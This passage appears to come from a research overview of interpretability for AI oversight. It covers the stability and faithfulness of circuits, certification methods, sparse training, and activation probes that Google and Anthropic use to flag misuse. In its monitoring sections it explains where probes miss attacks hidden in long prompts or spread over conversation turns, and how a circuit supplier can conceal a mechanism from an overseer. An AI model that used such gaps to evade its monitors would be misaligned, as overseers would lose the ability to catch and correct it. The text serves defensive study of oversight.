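The second check is whether another search would return the same circuit. In their later paper, Méloux and colleagues treat a circuit as a statistical estimate from a sample of prompts. They randomly resampled each original dataset 100 times, with some prompts repeated and others left out, and searched again on each new dataset. They also tried fresh datasets and paraphrased prompts. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on up to three tasks, including the one about Mary and John.

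They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two 20-edge circuits that share 15 edges score 15/25 = 0.6. The circuit error is the fraction of prompts on which a circuit's answer differs from the model's.

| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 |
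| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Some of this variation comes from the model. Even when Méloux and colleagues measured effects in GPT-2 small exactly, an edge's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its mean. EAP added more noise, so the variation often exceeded the mean. The final cut-off then keeps or drops whole edges based on small differences in their scores.

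The researcher's settings can matter even more. On a task about choosing a later year, two configurations of EAP-IG found circuits that were about equally faithful (errors of 0.19 and 0.20) but overlapped little (Jaccard index 0.086).

But many circuits in this study would have failed the first check. For the task about Mary and John, the seven configurations returned circuits of 3 to 12 edges in one of the Llama models, and their outputs differed from the model's on at least 69% of prompts. The instability of such circuits is weak evidence about faithful ones. The result for years is better evidence, because those circuits were right about 80% of the time.

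Other researchers have found more stable circuits. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports Jaccard indices between 0.8 and 1.0 for circuits found with three random seeds and different subsets of examples. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) presents CEAP, a method whose circuits vary less between samples than those from EAP-IG and are about as faithful. Part of the instability is therefore avoidable. But the same paper reports that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits, so a stable circuit for one template may not explain the model's behavior on another.

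Low overlap would matter less if the different circuits all implemented the same algorithm. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a study in which individual components changed during training while the algorithm stayed the same. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found, for one model and one task, that varying choices such as the score and the size of the circuit produced circuits whose functions were practically uncorrelated.

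For some purposes, an overseer can ignore differences between the circuits a search returns. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to build steering directions. Circuits found from two samples of examples overlapped only partly, with Jaccard indices of 0.58 to 0.77. Yet the resulting directions were nearly the same, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97 (1 means identical), and they changed the model's behaviour by similar amounts. Each direction is an average over many features, so it hardly depends on which edges the search returned.

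Méloux and colleagues provisionally suggest calling a circuit stable if the mean Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. A circuit that passes this test may still not be unique. When several circuits fit the behaviour perfectly, we cannot choose between them by collecting more data, and a consistent search may return the same one every time.

In their earlier study, Méloux and colleagues trained tiny networks and a larger one that told handwritten zeros from ones. They examined only the last few layers of the larger network and found 3,209 valid circuits there. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, each of the 3,209 can complete it, so the whole network has at least as many. Small networks trained on up to four tasks at once had fewer valid circuits. This may mean that models with many abilities also have fewer, but nobody has been able to count the circuits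 in a language model.

### What the circuit leaves out

Completeness is the extent to which a circuit accounts for the whole behaviour. One test is to remove the circuit and keep everything else. If the behaviour survives, other parts of the model can produce it too. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour. Components outside the circuit may deal with unusual cases.

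An average score can hide such cases. If a circuit matches the model perfectly on 950 prompts out of 1,000 and fails completely on the other 50, its average faithfulness may still be about 0.95. Those 50 failures hardly matter to a researcher who wants to know how the model usually does something, but they matter most to an overseer who has to vouch for the model. She should therefore look at the worst prompts as well as the mean.

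Removing Khadka's transferred circuits did almost eliminate the behaviours, leaving f between −0.05 and 0.04 (f can fall slightly below zero). But these circuits had 480 to 1,175 edges, and removing that many connections is a blunt intervention.

### Comparison with random circuits

A large enough circuit may look faithful no matter what it contains, and removing enough edges will damage almost any behaviour. The last check is therefore to repeat the tests on random circuits of the same size. In Khadka's experiments on the seven new behaviours, random circuits scored f = 0.

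The work on animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things, includes a similar ablation control in four models with up to about 4 billion parameters. Ablating the 20 highest-ranked parts of the circuit cut faithfulness to between 0.01 and 0.06, while ablating comparison groups left it between 0.58 and 0.76.

Stability scores need a baseline too, because two large random circuits also overlap by chance. *Explanation Multiplicity* reports a score of 0.2746 for discovered circuits of a fixed size and 0.4230 for random ones, where lower values mean more stability. The search clearly picked up something about the model, but the gap is modest.

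Random circuits are a weak baseline, and Khadka also compared the policy's circuits with circuits made from the same number of top-ranked EAP-IG edges. The policy's circuits were at least as faithful on nine of the ten behaviours. A new method that beats random circuits but not the top-ranked edges has not improved on EAP-IG's ranking.

### Do greedy searches succeed because they aim low?

Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular heuristics work because they find quasi-minimal circuits rather than minimal ones. Some of the evidence fits this. ACDC's results depend on the search order, as does the size of a quasi-minimal circuit, and the heuristics return circuits of very different sizes. For a simple syllogism, ACDC reached f = 0.9 with 108 edges and the MechRL policy with 290, while EAP-IG fell short with 3,000, so at least some of these circuits are far from the smallest.

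The explanation fits ACDC only roughly. ACDC accepts a small loss at each removal, and thousands of these losses can add up until the circuit is no longer sufficient, which may be what happened with capitals. ACDC also attempts more, because it tests edges individually and keeps only those that mattered when tested. If it kept retesting until no single edge could be removed, it would return what Hadad and colleagues call a locally minimal circuit, in which every part is a breaking point. EAP-IG selects edges by estimated scores and need not test any removals, so its circuits are not guaranteed to have a known breaking point.

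Quasi-minimality also cannot explain why the circuits are small. A search that guarantees only one component whose removal breaks the circuit could return nearly all of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges, yet ACDC's circuit for one behaviour has 67. More likely, the model uses only a small part of its network for some simple tasks, which makes those circuits easy to find. This is modest evidence that trained networks have the helpful structure Adolfi and colleagues doubt. It comes from short, artificial prompts and a lenient standard of faithfulness, and nobody knows how small the smallest circuits for these behaviours are.

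### Relying on a circuit that passes

Suppose a search returns 200 edges for a model's habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. On new prompts the circuit reaches f = 0.93, and resampling gives a Jaccard index of 0.85. Ablating the edges stops the habit. Random circuits neither reach a similar f nor stop the habit when ablated. The overseer can conclude that, on prompts like those she tested, these edges are enough to reproduce the habit closely and the model relies on them. The edges are good candidates for an edit and a reasonable place to look when the habit appears in a new setting.

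She cannot conclude that she has found the only mechanism or the smallest one. The ablation test covers only the current model, so she should repeat it after further training. She should also repeat it on any new kind of prompt before she relies on the edit there. If she wants to use the circuit to monitor the model, she has to compare it with a plain probe on the same prompts, because none of the four checks measures how well the circuit works as a monitor.

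The checks also need prompts that show the behaviour, which an auditor looking for an unknown trigger does not have. Passing 10,000 tests also doesn't prove that the behaviour is gone. If the model fails on one prompt in 5,000, a random sample of 10,000 prompts would miss every failure about 14% of the time.

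## Circuits that are certified, supplied or built in by training

An overseer may want more assurance than tests on prompts give, but have no efficient search that finds a correct circuit in every network. In that case, she can try to prove that a circuit found by a heuristic search is correct, check a circuit that someone else supplies, or work with a model whose developers trained it to have simple circuits.

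### Proofs that cover a region of inputs

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about a network's output for all of the infinitely many inputs in a region. Many verifiers compute upper and lower bounds on each neuron's activation, layer by layer. If a neuron's sum is x − 0.5, and x lies between 0.6 and 0.8, the neuron's activation lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and the verifier uses these bounds to compute the bounds for the next layer. If the final bounds are too loose to settle the question, the verifier splits the region into parts and tries each one. It ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout.

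Verifiers normally examine one network, whereas faithfulness is a comparison between two. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the model and a copy of the circuit into a single larger network, in which both receive the same input. They then ask the verifier to prove that

|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every z within ε of x.

Here f_G(z) and f_C(z) are the scores that the whole model and the circuit give to the correct answer, δ is the permitted difference, and x is an example image. An image z is within ε of x if no pixel differs by more than ε. In a variant of the proof that changes the ablation, everything outside the circuit can take any activations that inputs from a whole region could produce there, instead of being set to zero, and the circuit's output must stay close to the model's for all of them.

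Both proofs cover more than a local query and less than a global one. They hold for infinitely many images, but only those near the examples, so they don't cover a photograph of the same object from another angle.

### Four grades of minimality

A search can use any test of faithfulness, including a proof, to decide which components to remove. The size of the resulting circuit depends on how many tests the overseer can run. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality and illustrate them with their toy network, whose output always equals x₂. Its component v₁ copies x₂, v₂ and v₃ copy x₁, v₄ and v₅ are on when x₁ and x₂ differ, and v₆ is always off. The output is 1 if an odd number of components are on.

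| Grade | Requirement | Example | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one component breaks the circuit | {v₁, v₆} | v₆ does nothing |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} | v₂ and v₃ cancel out, so both can go together |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | {v₂, v₄} | A smaller circuit exists elsewhere |
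| Cardinally minimal | No sufficient circuit has fewer components | {v₁} | None as regards size |

Hadad and colleagues give {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} as an example of a quasi-minimal circuit. But removing any one of its components changes the output, so it is also locally minimal, and {v₁, v₆} shows the difference between quasi-minimality and local minimality more clearly. Subset-minimality is minimality in the usual sense.

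For a network with n components, the searches need very different numbers of tests.

| Search | Tests | Tests for n = 72 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | About log₂ n | 7 | Quasi-minimal |
| One pass that tries to remove each component once | n | 72 | Reaches a quasi-minimal circuit along the way |
| Repeated passes until no single component can go | At most n(n + 1)/2 | 2,628 | Locally minimal |
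| Every subset | 2ⁿ | 4.7 × 10²¹ | Cardinally minimal |

None of the three quick searches is certain to return a subset-minimal circuit. A single pass does return one if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. In that case, a component that the search could not remove early cannot be removed later, when the circuit is smaller, so the search does not need to test it again.

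The toy network violates this condition, since {v₁} is faithful and {v₁, v₂} is not. Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition holds when their two proofs are combined under strict requirements. The circuit must agree with the model over a region of inputs while the activations outside the circuit vary over a region at least as large. Any mixture of activations from that second region must also be possible there. Adding a component to the circuit then removes a source of variation, which makes the test easier to pass.

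Monotonicity also makes it possible to prove that no smaller circuit exists. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal breaks the whole model's behaviour. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set. In the network where either of two neurons, a and b, can turn the output on, the only blocking set of hidden neurons is {a, b}, so a circuit needs at least one of them, and {a} is a smallest circuit. In larger networks, finding the smallest set of components that includes at least one from every blocking set is NP-hard, but solvers can often do it in practice.

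Hadad and colleagues listed the blocking sets of up to three components in a network with 31, which takes at most 4,991 tests. These sets give a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. In some runs, the circuit from a single pass matched this bound, which proves that no faithful circuit is smaller.

Some uses of circuits need less than any of these grades. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the hardness of circuit discovery to the requirement that circuits be minimal, and its method for comparing networks only requires the user to identify components that are individually unimportant. This search takes little compute, but a and b are each unimportant in that sense, and removing them both turns the output off.

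### What the proofs cost

Hadad and colleagues compared circuits from two versions of the single pass. One version tested faithfulness on three sample inputs, and the other required a proof of faithfulness throughout the region around them. The networks were small image models, and the components were single neurons for handwritten digits and filters for the other images. A filter is a group of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in the image. The last column gives the share of the sampling version's circuits that were faithful over the whole region, counting only those for which the verifier reached an answer.

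| Images | Components | Average size, samples / proof | Average time, samples / proof | Sampled circuits faithful over the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour photographs | 72 | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.23 s / 50 min | 46.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.31 s / 10 min | 19.2% |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.11 s / 17 min | 27.6% |
| Airport runways | 8 | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 s / 3 min | 9.5% |

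All circuits from the proof-based version were faithful over the region by construction. They were only slightly larger, so the main drawback was the extra time needed to find them. The result shows that three samples establish little, even about nearly identical images.

Proofs about ablation were less useful for the colour photographs. The certified circuits kept about 66 of the 72 filters on average, and circuits found by ordinary ablation with the same tolerance were about as large. The guarantee is sound, but an overseer learns little about the mechanism from it.

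Certification weakens the premise that overseers need a general procedure for finding circuits. The search can be a heuristic that fails on some networks, because the verifier detects its errors on the network being examined. Some of the difficulty moves to the verifier, since proving such statements is itself NP-hard. Hadad and colleagues limited each query to 45 seconds and accepted that some would go unanswered.

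Current verifiers are far from being able to certify circuits in frontier models. They can handle some networks with millions of parameters, but transformers remain a major challenge. Each test with the colour photographs took about 41 seconds on average. At that rate, testing each of the 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small once would take 15 days, and each proof would probably take far longer because the network is so much larger. A suitable region is also harder to choose for text, because changing one token can completely change the meaning of a prompt.

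### Circuits that stay the same when the examples change

*Certified Circuits* offers a different guarantee, which concerns the examples used to find a circuit. The method works with any discovery algorithm.

1. Delete each example with probability p and run the algorithm on the rest.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears in the circuit.
3. Include a component if the evidence shows that it appears in more than a fraction τ of cases, exclude it if it is absent in more than τ, and otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the final circuit.

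With 99.9% confidence, the decisions to include or exclude a component then hold for every set of examples that differs from the original by at most

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

additions, deletions or replacements, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The standard settings for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, give log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to just one example. Raising p to 0.99 would extend it to 59 changes, but each run would then see only about one example in a hundred. The researcher therefore needs a large collection to start with.

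The method needs much less computation than verification because it doesn't prove anything about the network's calculations. It also reuses earlier calculations, so the 1,000 repetitions took only about 2.4 times as long as the ordinary search. On the task about Mary and John in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit used about 13% of the edges, while the circuit found by EAP-IG needed 30% to answer equally well.

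Stability is not evidence of faithfulness, though. A search that ignored its examples and always returned the same ten neurons would be perfectly stable. The results for images show how far the two can diverge. On a collection of unusually difficult photographs, the full model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. Each circuit was tested only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit that labelled every picture a crocodile would score 100% on crocodiles. To find out why the model fails on 93% of the photographs, an overseer needs a circuit that gets the same photographs wrong.

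*Certified Circuits* thus removes one source of error from a heuristic search, but the overseer still has to test faithfulness separately. The experiments used no language model larger than GPT-2 small. Nothing in the method limits it to small models, so whether it would work on frontier models depends mainly on whether the underlying search does.

### Checking a circuit that someone supplies

An overseer does not have to search for a circuit if a developer or another AI system gives her one. Checking it on 1,000 prompts takes 2,000 runs, one of the model and one of the circuit for each prompt. The check is the same whether the supplier found the circuit by an efficient method, by luck or after a year of work. If the supplier also claims that each of the circuit's 200 edges is needed, the overseer can remove them one at a time and repeat the comparison, which takes up to 200,000 more runs.

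A claim that the circuit is the smallest possible is harder to check, because every smaller candidate must be ruled out. The supplier can sometimes support the claim with a list of blocking sets, though a suitable list does not always exist. If faithfulness is monotonic and the supplier lists ten blocking sets, no two of which share a component, then every faithful circuit must include at least one component from each set. A faithful circuit with ten components is therefore as small as possible.

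Checking that a circuit agrees with its network on every input is hard even when the circuit's size doesn't matter. Suppose a network's inputs are each on or off, and it outputs 1 exactly when they solve a certain logic puzzle. A supplier removes the neurons that represent the puzzle, leaving a circuit that always outputs 0, and claims that it agrees with the network on every input. The claim is true exactly when the puzzle has no solution. An overseer can refute it by running the network and the circuit on one solution, but to confirm it she has to rule out every combination of inputs. A fast, reliable way to check every such claim would also quickly decide whether any given logic puzzle of this kind has a solution, which is an NP-hard problem.

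The supplier could help by adding a proof that the puzzle has no solution. One line is enough if the puzzle requires the first input to be both on and off. But theorists expect that some puzzles without solutions have no short proof of this. If they are right, an overseer who insists on a short proof would have to reject some circuits that are faithful on every input.

Checking also does not protect the overseer from a supplier who selects among correct circuits. In Hadad and colleagues' toy network, a supplier who wants to hide x₁'s role can offer {v₁}. To learn that x₁ plays a part, the overseer would have to ask for blocking sets, alternative circuits or the results of interventions on the whole network.

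When a circuit is supplied, no one needs a general procedure for finding it, as long as checking it on a finite set of inputs is enough. An overseer who can alter a model's activations can run this check even on frontier models, because it takes only a few extra runs per prompt. For claims about every input, checking the circuit becomes the hard part instead of finding it, unless something weaker than a proof is enough.

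### A conjecture about explanations one can check

In *A computational no-coincidence principle*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed such a substitute in 2025. It builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3, mathematicians would expect to find a reason, even if they could not prove the pattern. ARC's conjecture turns this principle into a precise statement about programs made of logic gates.

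Take a program that turns 3n bits into 3n other bits and is reversible, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. Call it special if no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs with that ending. If the program behaved like a random shuffle, each would have a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing the forbidden ending, so the chance that none does is roughly

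(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, about a million inputs each have a 1 in 1,024 chance, and the probability that the program is special is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A special program therefore almost certainly has some structure that makes it special. For example, the program that flips every bit is special because it turns final zeros into ones.

The conjecture claims that there is a fast checking algorithm V, which receives a program and a short text called advice, such that

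- for every special program, V accepts some piece of advice;
- for 99% of random programs, V accepts none.

Deciding whether a program is special is coNP-hard. If the conjecture required V to reject all programs that are not special, instead of 99% of random ones, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists think is false. Under the weaker requirement, V can accept some programs that are not special. For instance, a program might leave its first n bits alone and scramble the remaining 2n. Such a program has about a 37% chance of being special, and V has to accept advice that points out this structure, because otherwise it might reject a special program. Acceptance is therefore evidence that a surprising property has an explanation, but the property may still fail to hold.

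ARC cares about the conjecture because a trained network's success on its training data would also be very surprising in a random network. If all such surprises have explanations that a computer can check, there may be one for the whole network. ARC wants to use such explanations in automatic procedures, for example to estimate the probability of rare failures. The explanations need not be circuits, so the plan also doesn't assume that knowledge of a mechanism has to take the form of a circuit with strong properties.

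But the conjecture only says that advice exists and that V can check it quickly, not how to find it. ARC hopes to get the advice from the training process, for reasons explained in a later overview by an ARC researcher, who writes only for himself. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled in this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case, but an observer who had watched training could have recorded each structure as it formed.

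The conjecture remains open. ARC suspects that, if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics are too weak to prove it, although researchers could still find a checking algorithm that seems to work. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, with a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weaker version implies much stronger ones. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) poses the question for random neural networks instead of logic gates. ARC has said that a refutation might make it doubt that neural networks are explainable in its sense and lead it to change its research direction.

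The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has concentrated on a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. The later overview presents structure found during training as advice that should improve estimates of those outputs, but says researchers do not yet fully understand any non-trivial case. ARC's approach is therefore further from working on frontier models than certification, which already works on small ones.

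### Training a model to have small circuits

Developers can also try to train models whose circuits are easier to find. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained at OpenAI in which most weights are zero. After each training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, from all the weights at the start to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream, which discourages spreading one concept over many neurons.

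The models learned from Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find a circuit, they gave each node (a neuron or a single channel of the attention heads or residual stream) a switch and trained the switches to keep both the task error and the number of nodes left on low. They fixed nodes that were switched off at their average activation. Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as equally accurate circuits in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

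The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening mark, single or double, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark.

Gao and colleagues also used a circuit for closing nested lists in Python to predict an unknown failure. The model has to write two closing brackets after an inner list and one after a flat list. The circuit measures depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 100 give only 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 from a short flat list with one bracket in 10. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did. Dense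 models of similar ability made the same mistakes. The successful prediction is stronger evidence for the explanation than agreement on the original prompts, because without the circuit they would have had little reason to try these inputs.

The search is still a heuristic, and it often left unnecessary nodes in the circuits. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand. Sparse networks can also be hard to search. With 100 people and 1,000 friendships, the network that encodes a puzzle about friends has only 3,100 nonzero weights out of 101,100 possible weights between neighbouring layers. Finding a smallest circuit in such networks is NP-hard in general. The sixteenfold reduction applies to the networks that this training produced, and a developer who wanted to hide something in a sparse network could still do so.

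An honest developer, however, can design networks to have helpful structure, as Adolfi and colleagues hoped some might, so a search may not have to cope with every possible network. Design could also reduce the need for prompts that show the behaviour. The four main components of the circuit for quotation marks have just 41 edges to the rest of the model, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find the circuit by reading the weights. They are less hopeful about nested lists, where the relevant components have about 1,500 edges.

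### The price of sparse weights

For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but the model less capable. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and the model more capable, because those weights can be placed among more possible connections. But Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

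A larger obstacle is that sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Some of this may be avoidable, since many neurons die during training and current software handles sparse weights inefficiently. Gao and colleagues still expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones, and conclude that training a frontier model this way is infeasible.

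They also tried to connect sparse models to existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activations between it and a fixed dense model at each layer. When they altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect. Both tests used a four-layer dense model.

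A 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked at units smaller than circuits. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in Pythia-70m, a dense model with 70 million parameters. Explaining weights individually could help with a weakness of single-task circuits, which is that the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. It does not reduce the compute needed for training, and the models studied are still tiny by current standards.

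For frontier models, Gao and colleagues suggest saving computation by bridging a sparse model to the dense one only on a narrow but important range of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. This would explain less of the model. An overseer would then have to check that the sparse model reaches its answers in the same way as the dense one, including on inputs outside that range. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge a more basic risk, that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case, neither sparse training nor a faster search would produce a circuit that people could understand.

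## Monitoring a model without knowing its circuits

An overseer can monitor a model whose computations have no simple description, as long as she can detect from its activations when to raise an alarm. An alarm is a prediction, and she can check predictions against cases where she knows the answer, without knowing how the model works. She would usually use probes, which began as research tools. Barez and colleagues describe how probes flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used them to test whether a layer's activations contained information such as a word's syntactic category or the length of a sentence. AI companies now run probes on live traffic.

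### How to build a probe

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest version of the method takes six steps.

1. Collect prompts and label each one as an attack or as harmless.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations at one layer for every token. Kramár and colleagues used a layer near the middle.
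3. Choose a formula. A linear probe averages each activation over the prompt's tokens, multiplies each average x̄ by a weight w, and adds a constant b: score = w₁x̄₁ + w₂x̄₂ + … + b.
4. Train the weights and the constant so that attacks get high scores and harmless prompts get low ones. The model itself does not change.
5. On a second set of prompts, choose a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm.
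6. Test the probe on a third set, preferably from different sources.

For example, suppose two attacks produce average activations of (2, 1) and (1, 2) in a pair of neurons, and two harmless prompts produce (2, 0) and (0, 2). Neither neuron alone separates the attacks from the harmless prompts. But if both weights are 1 and the constant is 0, each attack scores 3 and each harmless prompt scores 2, so a threshold of 2.5 separates them.

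The labels require the most judgement. For a probe that detects lies, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. Labelling a reply therefore also requires testing whether the model knows the answer. Tens to hundreds of examples can be enough to train a linear probe, according to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), and developers usually have a language model write them because real examples are scarce.

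A probe sometimes works better when it uses more than one layer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic got the best results from a linear probe that used every layer, and the results got worse as they removed layers.

The threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and false alarms inconvenience many users. They were more tolerant of false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions, which can look much like attacks.

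### Why probes are cheap

A probe uses activations that the model computes anyway. A linear probe on all L layers of a model, with d activations per layer, needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation, or 2Ld operations per token. For 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, that is about 377,000 operations. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a separate language model of 4 billion parameters, which needs about 8 billion operations to read the same token, or about 21,000 times as many.

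The computation a probe needs also grows more slowly than the model does. Most of a transformer's weights are in matrices whose size grows with the square of the width, d, so doubling the width roughly quadruples the computation needed to run the model but only doubles that needed to run the probe.

Training a probe requires no search through subsets of neurons. The same is true of the query for concept-responsive ("gnostic") neurons, which Adolfi and colleagues showed to be tractable. Unlike that query, a probe can combine neurons that are individually ambiguous and tolerate some mistakes. Finding the linear rule with the fewest errors is NP-hard in general, so training instead minimises a smooth penalty for bad scores, which standard methods can do efficiently. The resulting probe may not make the fewest possible errors, but the overseer can measure how many it makes.

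### Probes for misuse at Google and Anthropic

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on long prompts as well, many with over 900,000 tokens of code. The table shows how often five monitors made mistakes. The last is a separate language model that reads the prompt.

| Monitor | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long |
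|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Attention probe, which gives some tokens more weight | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring single tokens | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring window of ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% |

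The linear probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt because averaging scores over the whole prompt dilutes the signal. Suppose an attack of 100 tokens scores 5 per token and is surrounded by 900,000 tokens of code that score −1 each. The average over the prompt is about −0.999, almost the same as for harmless code, while the average over ten tokens of the attack is 5. Using only the highest scores avoids this dilution but can cause false alarms, because a long prompt contains more harmless tokens that might score highly by chance. The probe that used the highest-scoring single tokens flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

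Knowing a circuit would not have prevented this failure. The window probe caught 97% of the long attacks using activations from the same model, so the model represented them in a form that a probe could read. The fault was in the linear probe's formula, and the researchers could find and correct it by testing on long prompts.

The window probe came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash in overall error at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. But it missed 26% of attacks that develop over several turns of a conversation, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%, even though the probe's training data included such conversations. This work informed the probes that Google has since deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

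Cunningham and colleagues built a system to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores each exchange while Claude is writing its answer, but the labels used to train the probe describe whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may begin with the same harmless text as a harmless one. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to give that shared text an intermediate score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the tokens with the highest scores, so that the harmless beginning of a harmful exchange hardly counted.

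The system ran for a month on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025, and did not require anyone to know how Claude processes a question about weapons. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, a language model trained for the task, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. It used about one-fortieth of the computation of an earlier design in which a language model read every exchange. Testers spent around 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts to get past the system and found one serious vulnerability.

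Anthropic has since extended the approach to misuse of Claude's cybersecurity abilities. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company was deploying probes to flag potential cases in real time. Cyber Security News reported that there were six probes, introduced with Claude Opus 4.6.

### Why most alarms can be false

A probe that is right 99% of the time on harmless conversations can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful. Its probe catches 95% of the harmful conversations (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would then flag 95 harmful conversations and 9,999 harmless ones.

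| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| No alarm | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or 0.94%. In general, the share of real alarms is

r · p / (r · p + f · (1 − p)),

where r is the recall, f the false-positive rate and p the proportion of conversations that are harmful. For half of the alarms to be real at the same recall, the probe could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in 10,500.

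Researchers often report a probe's AUROC, but it does not show whether the probe meets such a standard. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, while the company has to use one threshold with a very low false-positive rate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) distinguishes a high score from a valid alarm, and notes that a monitor with an AUROC of 0.998 may not have identified malicious content at all.

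The alarms become far more useful if a language model then reads the flagged conversations. In the example, it would have to read only 10,094, about 1% of all conversations. If it recognises 90% of the harmful ones among these and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, about 86 real alarms and 100 false ones remain, so 46% are real. The company can also lower the probe's threshold to catch more harmful conversations, because a false alarm from the probe now leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

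This calculation assumes that the second stage makes different mistakes from the first. The harmless conversations that the probe flags probably look more suspicious than average. If the second stage wrongly flags 20% of them, about 2,000 false alarms remain and only 4% of alarms are real. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less with a language-model classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores did with each other. This helps explain why their system averages the probe's and classifier's scores for exchanges that reach the second stage.

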